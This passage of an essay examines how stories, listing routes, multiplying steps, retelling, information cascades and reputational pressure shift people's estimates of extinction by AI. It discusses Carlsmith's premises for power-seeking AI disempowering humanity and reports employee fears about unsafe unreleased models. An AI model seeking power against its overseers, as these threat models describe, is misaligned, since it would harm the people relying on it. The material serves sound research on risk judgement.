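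Experts make this error too. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates. People find a story easier to believe when it includes a reason for what happens, and the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

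The extinction scene in *AI 2027* describes one of many ways AI could kill everyone, so it must be less probable than extinction by any means over the same period. But it would be a mistake to dismiss extinction because one detailed version of it sounds silly. Even if the scenario has only one chance in a thousand of happening as written, that is almost no evidence about the overall probability of extinction, because nearly any detailed story about the future is similarly unlikely, including the reassuring ones.

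Some researchers would say that such stories were never meant to show how probable an outcome is. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) write in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* that scenario planners believe there are too many possible futures to judge them by anything except plausibility, whereas forecasters try to calculate odds. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* defines plausibility partly by whether people can imagine a future and organise it into a narrative, so a plausible future need not be probable. One academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made the same point about the "wonderful stories" in popular books on superintelligence, which make the risk easy to talk about without showing that it is the greatest one.

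*The narrative bias revisited* (Betsch, Haase and colleagues, 2015) addresses how much stories change the numbers people give, as opposed to how they feel. The researchers told students in Erfurt about a vaccine against an invented disease. The students read that either 5% or 40% of vaccinated people suffered side effects, then read 20 personal accounts from an online forum, of which either one (5%) or eight (40%) reported side effects. Because the statistic and the stories varied over the same range, the researchers could compare their influence directly.

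The stories had less than a fifth of the statistic's effect on students who gave a percentage, but about one and a half times its effect on those who marked on a line how risky the vaccine seemed. Asking for a percentage therefore seems to protect a judgement from much of the influence of stories. But these students had a statistic in front of them to copy. People estimating the chance of extinction by AI have no such figure, so stories may influence their answers far more.

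### Listing the ways it could happen

Support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, gives a more exact account of how a description can change a probability. In this theory, people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description brings to mind a certain amount of evidence, called its support, *s*. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is then

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

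Suppose a reader assigns a support of 1 to "AI causes human extinction" and 9 to "AI does not cause human extinction". The reader will put the probability of extinction at 10%. Now someone rewords the first statement as "AI causes human extinction through an engineered pandemic, autonomous weapons or any other means". The event is the same, but the list reminds the reader of possibilities they had overlooked. If the support rises to 2, the probability becomes 2/11, or about 18%.

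This is called unpacking. If A consists of two separate routes, A₁ and A₂, the theory predicts that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Listing the ways an event could happen raises people's estimates of its probability, and asking about each way separately and adding up the answers raises the total further. Tversky and Koehler asked people what share of American deaths had natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. When they asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the average answers were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. The true figure was about 92%, so asking separately made the total more accurate. If someone's estimate rises after they see a list of routes to a catastrophe, it may now be too high, or it may have been too low before because they had forgotten some of the routes.

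Tetlock found a case where unpacking clearly did harm. As *Mind Wide Open* recounts, he had political experts work through scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy, as business consultants do to reduce their clients' overconfidence. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, those for Canada added up to 158% on average. The probabilities of outcomes that can't happen together can't add up to more than 100%, so some of them were certainly too high. Scaling a total of 158% back to 100% would cut a 30% estimate to about 19%.

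The experts also became less accurate, because they had raised their estimates for events that did not happen. The effect was strongest among specialists in the topic who were also "foxes", Tetlock's name for thinkers who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory. Foxes normally forecast better than others, but on this task dogmatic experts did better because they refused to take the odder scenarios seriously. Tetlock and Lebow, in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found a similar trade-off when experts considered how history might have gone differently. Experts with strong theories tended to reject the idea that events had nearly taken another course, while those who put more effort into exploring alternatives risked giving too much probability to too many of them.

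This should worry the safety community, where people admire open-mindedness and spend a lot of time on scenarios. But the exercise raised the experts' probability estimates for every outcome they explored. A group that explored only the ways humans might survive would presumably become too optimistic. The direction of the error depends on which futures people explore, and people who work on preventing disasters mostly explore disasters.

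Unpacking can also lower an estimate. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) showed people the routes to an outcome and the probability of each. Each route is less likely than the outcome itself, and people who saw these smaller numbers judged the outcome less likely. This happened even when the researchers stated the correct total, and for both good and bad outcomes. Adding an unlikely route could lower the judged likelihood even though it raised the true one. People seem to respond to how small the individual numbers look instead of adding them up.

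Earlier experiments found a related effect without giving people any numbers. People thought death from disease less likely when the question named pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis than when it said only "disease", because these are not the illnesses that most people die of. So a list of routes to catastrophe will probably raise estimates if the routes are convincing and have no figures attached. If each has a figure such as 0.5%, or if the routes sound far-fetched, the list could make readers less worried.

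### Multiplying the steps

Unlike a list of alternative routes, any one of which would be enough, an outcome can also be broken into steps that must *all* happen. Its probability is then calculated by estimating each step and multiplying. The result is very sensitive to the estimates. With six steps at 65% each, it is about 8%. At 80% each it is about 26%, and at 90% it is about 53%. Many people would use 80% and 90% almost interchangeably in conversation, but using 90% instead of 80% for all six steps roughly doubles the result.

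The best-known estimate of this kind for AI comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith divided one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and understand strategy | 65% | 65% |
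| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

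Carlsmith's estimate was about 5% (later more than 10%). If the probability of each premise except the last were ten percentage points higher, the total would be about 12%, and if each were ten points lower, it would be about 2%. Carlsmith's low and high inputs gave a range from about 1% to about 40%. The central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood and which considerations were salient. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that salience can change a careful estimate tenfold without new evidence.

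Yudkowsky believes that splitting an event into stages and multiplying their probabilities makes estimates too low. His example in *The multiple stage fallacy* is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. By the time Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

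Yudkowsky blames three habits. People don't properly imagine a world in which the earlier stages have happened, they overlook other ways of reaching the same result, and they avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%. That last habit can make anything look unlikely if there are enough stages, and a motivated sceptic can keep adding them.

Multiplying the chances of separate steps can give too low a figure when the steps share a cause. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI, and each of six steps towards disaster has a 90% chance if it is careless and a 40% chance if it is careful. Each step on its own has a 65% chance, and multiplying these gives 8%. But the real chance of all six is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.4⁶, which is about 27%. Each step that happens is evidence that the world is careless, so the correct figure rises from 65% for the first step to about 89%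 for the last. Using 65% for all six steps is a mistake, but multiplication is valid if the later figures take account of the earlier steps.

Silver's forecast is weaker evidence than it looks. Trump's win surprised many people, so a low estimate may have been reasonable in advance, as *Multiple stage fallacy* concedes. Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman, who had used the method to estimate whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps and that one route was far more likely than the others. He also asked for more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy, which was fair because two disputed cases can't establish a general bias.

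Laboratory research had suggested the opposite bias, that people fail to multiply probabilities along a chain of independent events and so overestimate the chance that all of them happen. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) suggests that Yudkowsky's point may help explain this. In everyday life, success at one stage usually makes success at the next more likely, so people who don't multiply may be following a habit that normally serves them well.

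Carlsmith anticipated much of this criticism, warning that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, that it is hard to imagine really learning that the earlier premises are true, and that catastrophe could happen even if some premises are false. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for that last reason. The report also includes a version of the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%, and a version that estimates the chance that things go well. But Carlsmith deliberately made the versions agree, and admits to being used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. A proper test would give each version to people who had not seen the others.

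Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Yudkowsky's co-author, thinks Carlsmith's 5% estimate is "much too low". In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares agrees that the risk is at least that high but disputes the reasoning. He assigns probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to three premises, which multiply to about 77%. They disagree partly because Carlsmith lists things that must go wrong for humans to lose control, while Soares thinks many things must go right for humans to survive.

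Six steps at 80% each give a 26% chance of catastrophe if all must happen for catastrophe, but a 74% chance if all must happen for survival. The person supplying the numbers can be equally moderate in both cases. Which description is better depends on whether a world that does nothing special about AI ends up safe or in disaster, and that is most of what the two sides disagree about.

Listing many alternatives can also bias an estimate. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if someone slightly overestimates the probability of each route, the errors add up. If ten routes each have a true probability of 0.5%, the total is 5%, but someone who feels silly giving any route less than 2% will arrive at 20%. The post adds that people rarely do this sum and are more likely to call the case for disaster "disjunctive", meaning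 that it could happen in many ways, which leaves the listener with the impression that it must be likely.

Both complaints come from the same reluctance to use extreme probabilities, which makes long chains of steps look too unlikely and long lists of routes look too likely. Estimating the outcome as a whole doesn't solve this. In both the report and the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith argues that a single overall guess can hide how many things have to happen.

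### Headlines and a public talk

Very few experiments have tested whether stories or arguments about AI catastrophe change people's estimates of it. The largest are the Zurich experiments on public worry about AI, which also measured how dramatic warnings affect belief in the danger itself. In each of the three studies, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions on one of three topics (existential risk, immediate harms or benefits), or to a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ only in content.

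People who read headlines about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing existential harm. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The third study also found an increase of 0.31 on a ten-point scale, but this was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. Because participants were randomly assigned, the headlines almost certainly caused the increase. But reading five alarming headlines in a row had only a small effect, and participants still rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones.

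A rating of capability also differs from a P(doom). Respondents rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, and someone can believe that AI could destroy humanity without expecting it to. Hoes and Gilardi saw this problem and added a separate question about what would happen within ten years, but the effects they report for that question concern immediate harms. The design also can't separate the effect of vividness from that of information, because a headline about an expert's warning informs readers who didn't know that experts were worried. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that describing AI in human terms may contribute by making speculative minds feel vivid, but says this still needs testing.

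Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied a much longer exposure to the arguments. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to Soares for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

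The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the ranges were broad, and 61% of people did not change their answer. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The size of the change depended strongly on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
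| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among self-described experts comes from two people and may well be due to chance. The pattern in the other groups is clearer. Those groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain the newcomers' larger rise.

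Kestin and Soares acknowledge several limits of the study. Most importantly, it had no control group. People who go to a talk with such an alarming title are not typical, and their estimates were already very high. They may also have felt pressure to give higher numbers after listening to the speaker, even anonymously. The study covered a single event with a single speaker, who was one of the two researchers.

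### Learning or salience

Kestin and Soares interpret the results as people updating their beliefs, partly because those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. But a vivid story can increase confidence too, so this doesn't show whether people were updating or reacting to the vividness. The pattern by familiarity doesn't show this either, because newcomers had the most to learn, but the images were also freshest for them.

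For a move from 50% to 70% to reflect learning, Bayes' rule requires evidence more than twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not, because the odds go from even to 7 to 3. The fact that Soares gave the talk can't be that evidence, because he would presumably have given it in either case. The quality of the arguments might count. If a newcomer expected a weak case and heard a strong one, or heard poor answers to good objections, a large change could be reasonable. Someone who expected a professional advocate to be persuasive would learn much less from being persuaded.

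A control group that answered both surveys but heard a talk on another subject would show how much of the change came from the event, but not why the event had that effect. To find out why, researchers would need to assign people at random to at least two other versions. One group would read the same arguments and objections in plain prose, without scenes or characters. Another would hear a gripping story of an AI catastrophe that contained no arguments new to them. If the plain arguments produced most of the change, that would suggest learning, while a similar change from the story alone would suggest salience. A second anonymous survey some weeks later, away from the speaker, would reduce the social pressure and show whether the change lasted after the images had faded.

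Even this would leave some doubt, because people can learn from a story. Someone who had never considered that an AI might pay humans to work for it could learn from a story that this is a real possibility, just as the people who underestimated natural deaths benefited from a reminder about cancer. Tetlock's exercise suggests a stricter check. Before and after the talk, researchers could ask separate random groups to estimate the probability of one outcome each: extinction, permanent disempowerment with survivors, or all other futures combined. Good arguments can move probability from one of these outcomes to another, but they can't make all three more likely. If the three averages added up to 100% before the talk and 130% afterwards, learning could not explain the extra 30 points.

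## Experiments and surveys on what people pass on and what they hold back

Most people base their P(doom) partly on posts, conversations with colleagues and the views of well-known researchers, and the people they hear from choose what to repeat and what to leave out. If people pass on frightening claims more readily than reassuring ones, estimates could rise without any new evidence about AI. Others will hear estimates that are too low if people keep their worries to themselves for fear of looking foolish.

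### Retelling a risk

Psychologists study retelling with diffusion chains, which work like the children's game of Telephone. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) used 15 chains of about ten people each. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles with differing views on triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, and then discussed it freely with a second person. The second person discussed it with a third, and so on. The researchers recorded the conversations and tracked 61 pieces of information through them.

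Most of the facts disappeared. In one typical chain, the first conversation included 30 pieces of information. Only 13 reached the next conversation and three reached the last, all distorted. People added seven new pieces, two of which lasted to the end. The chains also ended up focusing on different topics, such as Greenpeace protests in one and breastfeeding in another.

Reassuring statements disappeared faster than alarming ones. The researchers' fitted curves imply that about 11% of the reassuring statements were left by the tenth person, compared with about 24% of the alarming ones. The conversations became shorter but, on balance, more alarming. People who considered triclosan more dangerous tended to drop more of the reassuring statements, although the correlation was weak.

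Listeners moved a little under halfway from their own view towards the one they heard:

new rating = old rating + 0.45 × (share of negative statements − old rating)

The ratings run from 0 (not dangerous at all) to 1 (extremely dangerous), and the share leaves out neutral statements. For example, someone who starts at 0.4 and hears a message that is 80% negative moves to 0.58. Moussaïd and colleagues built this rule into a simulation in which speakers also bend the message towards their own opinion. Groups turned a neutral message into an alarming one if they started out worried, and into a reassuring one if they started out unworried. The real participants' starting ratings averaged 0.65, which may be why their conversations drifted towards alarm. By the same logic, retelling should push estimates up among people who already fear AI and down among those who find the danger silly.

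The experiment is weaker evidence that listeners became more afraid. The participants knew nothing about triclosan beforehand, so the researchers used their attitudes to chemicals in food and cosmetics as the starting point. The fitted line implies that someone who heard a message exactly as negative as their starting attitude ended up 0.14 lower, a drop the simulation leaves out. Perhaps triclosan worried people less than chemicals in general. A follow-up, *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, found that stress weakened the spread of alarm, so frightened people don't necessarily spread fear.

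### Dreaded topics

*Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) tested whether dread makes messages drift further toward the negative as people pass them on. It compared nuclear energy with food additives, which people dread less. In the study, 154 people in 14 chains wrote messages to one another, and the first person in each chain read articles containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements. Across all the messages, 74% of the positive or negative statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% for food additives. Negativity rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the food additive chains.

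The experiment doesn't establish Jagiello and Hills's conclusion that dread speeds up the drift. The rise was significant for one topic and not for the other, but a direct test found no significant difference between the two rises (p = 0.62). Participants' own ratings of the danger also rose by similar amounts for both topics. People did write more negatively about nuclear energy overall. Dread could explain that, but so could the articles' descriptions of real accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima.

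The researchers also tried to correct the drift. After the fifth person, each chain split into two branches. In one, the sixth person received only the fifth person's message, and in the other, they also read the original balanced articles. The articles made the next message more accurate, with 20% of statements distorted instead of 61%. But they did not restore the balance on nuclear energy, where people who read both the articles and the fifth person's message wrote more negatively than the first readers, who had seen only the articles.

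This suggests that someone who first hears about AI extinction from an alarmed friend may read a balanced summary of the arguments differently from someone who starts with the summary. A person who first met the idea as a joke about killer robots may take the summary too lightly, though the experiment didn't test that. People who already knew more about the topic changed their minds less. They also passed on less negativity, although this result was not significant for nuclear energy alone.

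### Rising numbers and missing caveats

Probabilities can also change as people repeat them. *Subjective Probability Increases Across Communication Chains* (Harris, Kau and Liefgreen, 2024) reports four studies in which participants translated a probability from words into a number or from a number into words. Other participants translated the result back, for five to seven stages in all. The probabilities increased over the chain.

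Dread can't be the main cause, because the increase occurred for severe, mild and even positive events. The researchers favor the explanation that talking about an event's probability draws attention to the event happening rather than not happening. If so, whether the estimated risk rises or falls depends on which outcome is mentioned. "A 10% chance that AI kills everyone" might become "a real possibility" and then "20%", while "a 90% chance that we survive" might become "almost certain" and then "97%". Repeating the exact figure avoids this shift.

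Caveats are even more likely than numbers to be lost in retelling. In *Lost in Transmission*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2024) ran experiments with more than 5,000 people. Some participants listened to forecasts of house prices and a retailer's revenue, and earned money for passing them on accurately in voice messages. The researchers varied the forecast and how reliable it sounded, and compared people who heard the original recordings with people who heard the retold versions. Retelling removed 34% of listeners' sensitivity to the forecast itself, but 91% of their sensitivity to its reliability.

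As a result, people who heard the retellings changed their beliefs equally after reliable and unreliable forecasts, while people who heard the originals changed their beliefs about half as much after an unreliable forecast as after a reliable one. The speakers remembered how reliable the forecasts were, since they could answer questions about it afterwards, but it didn't come to mind while they were talking. A reminder on the screen fixed the problem.

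Estimates of AI risk come with unusually heavy caveats. Hinton called such figures a wild guess, and Carlsmith's 5% came with a range of about 1% to 40%. If listeners hear only "10%" or "5%", they will give too much weight to guesses and too little to careful analysis. They will also give too much weight to a casual "basically zero". Retelling also made people change their beliefs less on average, so it can weaken a well-founded warning as well as strengthen a poor one.

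None of these participants were discussing AI. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation*, an experiment on health advice, found that media messages stressing the risks made people see generative AI as riskier, but fear of bad medical advice is very different from fear of extinction.

### When reassurance spreads further

In some situations, reassurance spreads more easily than alarm. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments* (Shirado, Crawford and Christakis, 2020) reports an experiment with 2,480 people in 108 online groups. Everyone started with $2 and could pay $1 at any time to "evacuate". Anyone who hadn't evacuated lost everything if a disaster struck. One person in every 10 to 60 knew whether a disaster was coming, and every player could send "Safe" or "Danger" signals to four neighbours.

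Of 152 uninformed people who played alone, 43% evacuated. When a disaster was coming, people in most networks were less likely to evacuate than people playing alone, even though someone in their group knew the truth. No type of network did better than playing alone. Safe signals spread faster than danger signals, whether or not they were true. When no disaster was coming, the safe signals helped by preventing needless evacuations.

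The difference from the triclosan chains may arise because acting on a warning cost these players half their money, whereas people discussing triclosan did not have to act on what they heard. Similarly, someone who reads about AI risk out of interest can accept an alarming claim without giving anything up, but an employee might have to give up a career, and an investor a fortune. If this explanation is right, alarm should spread most easily among people who would not have to act on it, but nobody has tested this for AI.

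Experience also affects which messages spread. In *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, people played a similar game repeatedly. When a disaster was coming, false reassurance spread further than true warnings in the first round, but warnings spread further in later rounds. People can't learn from extinction this way, though they might learn something from smaller AI accidents.

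### Five warnings or one

An accurate warning can mislead someone who hears it several times. Suppose a person starts with a P(doom) of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and then hears warnings from five researchers. Each warning is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, so one warning should triple the odds. If the researchers all reached their conclusions independently, the odds rise to 243 to 99, or about 71%. If four of them copied the first, the five warnings are only one piece of evidence, and the person's P(doom) should be about 3%.

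| Independent warnings among the five | Odds of catastrophe | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 99 | 3% |
| 2 | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| 3 | 27 to 99 | 21% |
| 4 | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 71% |

The person hears from five people in every case. Counting copies as separate evidence is called double counting, and it can lower an estimate as easily as raise it. Someone who starts at 10% and hears five independent reassurances, each of which cuts the odds to a third of what they were, should end up below 0.05%. If four of the five are copies of the first, they should end up at about 3.6%.

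Copying can be rational for each person who does it. Economists have a simple model of how this leads to an information cascade, in which people adopt a view because others hold it. For example, people might decide one after another whether a technology is dangerous. Each has a private clue that is right 75% of the time, and can see earlier people's conclusions but not their clues. If the first two say "dangerous", the third should agree even if their own clue points to safety, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so a thousand people may agree on the basis of two clues.

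The group can also agree on the wrong answer. Suppose danger and safety are equally likely at the start, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own clue. The first two clues are both right with probability 9/16 and both wrong with probability 1/16. Otherwise the two clues cancel out and the process starts again. So the group settles on the wrong answer one time in ten, however large it is. It is as likely to miss a real danger as to see one that isn't there.

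Cascades depend on people seeing each other's conclusions without the reasons. A reader of an open letter signed by hundreds of researchers learns little about how many of them examined the question themselves. Exact probabilities with arguments attached are more informative, but readers can still count the same evidence twice if each person has already moved towards everyone else's figure. It helps if people also state the number they would have given before hearing from others.

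It is hard to tell how much of the agreement about AI comes from copying. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising highly capable AI, publicly supported the warning. All three had worked at Anthropic and may well have relied on much of the same evidence, so their warnings should count for more than one warning but less than three from people who had never met. Similarly, if a hundred researchers dismiss extinction as science fiction because their colleagues do, their agreement is weaker evidence than a hundred independent judgments.

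### The cost of warning

People can only copy the opinions they hear, and some never reach them. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with a total of 5,342 participants, including AI researchers, local policymakers and legal experts. In these studies, people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks because they feared that, if nothing happened, others would see them as alarmist and blame them for wasting society's resources.

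This fear is reasonable, because most unlikely events don't happen, even when the warnings about them were good. Someone who correctly identifies ten unrelated risks, each with a 5% chance of happening, has about a 60% chance of seeing none of them happen. If none do, an audience that judges warnings only by whether the disaster happens will think this person was wrong ten times.

Caviola and colleagues found that people were more reluctant to warn of a risk when it was speculative, with no objective evidence, and when they would be the only one warning. The first condition fitted AI extinction well for many years. The second fits much less well since prominent researchers began warning about it publicly, so people are probably less reluctant now. *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, an essay on cold fusion, adds that scientists who raise novel risks may face disapproval for holding unconventional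 views as well as for predicting doom.

The studies are about whether people are willing to warn others, not how likely they privately think the danger is. But if worried people stay silent, those who learn from what others say could make lower estimates. Caviola and colleagues suggest letting experts warn anonymously, which would protect them from blame but make it harder to tell when several warnings come from the same source.

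In 2013, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues compared past climate projections with what happened later and concluded that climate scientists had tended to err "on the side of least drama". For example, sea levels had risen faster than the central projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The researchers suggested that scientists associate good science with restraint and so hesitate to announce dramatic findings. The review has stronger evidence that projections were low than it has for this explanation, because an incomplete model of melting ice could produce a low projection even if no one held back.

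Public predictions of climate apocalypse have been too alarming, whereas official climate projections have been too calm. Among 79 predictions of apocalypse, those made before 2000 placed it an average of 22 years away, and those made later placed it an average of 21 years away. P(doom) estimates have come from both careful reports and social media posts, so we can't infer from the climate record which way they are likely to err.

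### Misjudging colleagues

When people hide their doubts or fears, a group can develop pluralistic ignorance, in which most members misjudge what the others privately believe. The technology company AE Studio looked for this by asking roughly 125 alignment researchers how much they agreed with various statements, and then how much they thought the alignment community agreed (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, 2024).

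Most respondents did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans at most intellectual work, within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. They also wrongly predicted that colleagues would see making AI safer and making it more capable as incompatible. AE Studio found a similar pattern in a separate survey of about 250 effective altruists, who overestimated how promising other effective altruists considered work on AI risk.

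If researchers overestimate how alarmed their colleagues are and defer to them, their own estimates will rise. Everyone could privately doubt that AGI is close but treat everyone else's supposed confidence as evidence that it is. The survey doesn't show that anyone did this, and it covered the arrival of AGI, not P(doom). The XPT came closer to a direct test because its participants predicted one another's forecasts.

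Another possible explanation is that the sample was unrepresentative. AE Studio recruited respondents by posting on LessWrong, and one critic suspected that they were mostly junior and less involved in the field. AE Studio replied that about 80% received funding for their work and 18% led or helped to lead an organisation. But Marks has said that at AI companies, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If the same was true of alignment researchers in 2024 and the most senior ones skipped the survey, respondents may have described the whole community quite accurately. However, respondents predicted the sample's views on research priorities very well, which suggests that the sample wasn't wildly unusual.

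Outsiders can also misjudge the field. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 safety experts and found more opposition to the standard views than expected. The views of researchers outside the safety community may differ even more from the impression headlines give. In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named an existential threat from out-of-control AI as their main worry, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. This is weak evidence about the probabilities they assign, because someone can put extinction at 5% and still worry more about misuse that is already happening.

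### Signalling in both directions

People might lower their stated P(doom) to sound sober to outsiders, or raise it to show seriousness or loyalty within the safety community. The evidence that they lower it is better.

In experiments by Caviola and colleagues, people expected that giving warnings would damage their reputation, which gives them a reason to sound moderate. One respondent to a 2020 survey of researchers working on AI risk recalled feeling uneasy about giving their genuine probabilities. The respondent also noticed that they had unintentionally given unusually low probabilities of transformative AI arriving within ten years in two conversations with people likely to be put off by high figures. This is only one person's account, but it comes close to the comparison that matters, because the audience changed while the evidence stayed the same.

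The claim that people inflate their P(doom) to fit in with the safety community is still conjecture. Narayanan and Kapoor proposed it but didn't measure it. AE Studio's survey results make it a little more plausible, since people who overestimate their colleagues' alarm would aim too high when trying to match it. But the survey didn't show that anyone changed an answer for this reason.

Extreme estimates also don't show whether people are reporting sincere views or signalling which side they are on. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who gives a 99% chance of catastrophe, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Listeners can tell from either number which side the speaker is on, but someone who sincerely held that view would give the same number.

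Axios reported a third accusation from critics, that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would favour established companies. Coxon's resignation is some evidence against this, at least in Coxon's case, because people rarely give up a job to advertise their former employer's product. Such a sacrifice can show that someone is sincere, though a sincere person may still be badly wrong. Giving a number in a post takes much less sacrifice, so it is weaker evidence of sincerity.

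### A deleted section and private fears

People sometimes leave out a line of argument because they expect readers to reject it. This differs from deliberate secrecy, in which people withhold an idea because they think spreading it would be dangerous. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch has described a case from 2018, when Critch drafted a report on research that could reduce existential risk from AI. The draft included an overview of psychological biases that might lead researchers to misjudge that research. A prospective coauthor asked Critch to remove the overview, arguing that academic AI researchers would be too unfamiliar with cognitive science, and Critch did. The coauthor later withdrew from the report, and Critch came to think the overview should probably have gone back in.

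The stated reason was unfamiliarity, not embarrassment. As context, Critch recalls that academics in 2018 were very reluctant to acknowledge existential risk from AI for "fear of looking weird". But this is Critch's recollection, without the coauthor's account, and a coauthor might object to a section on psychology in a computer science report for ordinary editorial reasons.

The deleted material mostly argued that researchers would underestimate the danger, so the cut removed a case for higher estimates. The material covered the illusion of control, people's tendency to grow fonder of things they see often, their reluctance to abandon a failing project, and optimism bias. Critch included optimism bias among findings that had held up well in repeat experiments. But Harris and colleagues' work on comparative optimism shows that a result can be easy to repeat and still be largely a product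 of how researchers measure it, so parts of the case were weaker than they looked.

By 2026, the fear of looking weird had clearly faded at the leading AI companies, where senior researchers were discussing extinction under their own names. But employees were telling reporters things they did not say publicly. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. These sources said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely.

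In their responses, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputed that employees are afraid. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It also cited delays in training a recent model to allow for more security work.

The two dozen sources are a small share of the people at two large companies, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist. Mills reports no probabilities, so readers can't tell how far anyone's private P(doom) differs from their public one. Some of the sources also know how the unreleased models behaved in tests, which outsiders don't. If their estimates are higher than the public's, the difference could come from that knowledge rather than from distortion.

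By March 2024, workers at leading AI companies already had similar concerns, according to a government-commissioned report covered in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024). Employees who stay in their jobs may still be worried. Marks attributed companies' continued work on AI to commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors (Fortune, 2026). An employee could accept that reasoning and keep working while holding a high P(doom).

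Employees at several AI companies told Mills that executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks are. Marks says concern rises with seniority, and Coxon says many executives express fears in private that they soften for the press. These accounts may describe different people. But if Coxon is right, junior employees who hear only the public version will underestimate how alarmed their executives are. That would be pluralistic ignorance in the opposite direction from the one AE Studio found.

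## Cases of secrecy and taboo around the worst outcomes

People who keep quiet about their fears of AI usually make that choice alone, but sometimes a group makes a rule. Between 2010 and 2019, in and around the safety community, a moderator banned a topic, a research institute stopped publishing by default, and an organisation advised writers not to dwell on how terrible the future could be. The people responsible explained their reasons in writing, but it is much harder to find out whether the rules changed anyone's estimate of a worst-case outcome.

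### Harmful truths

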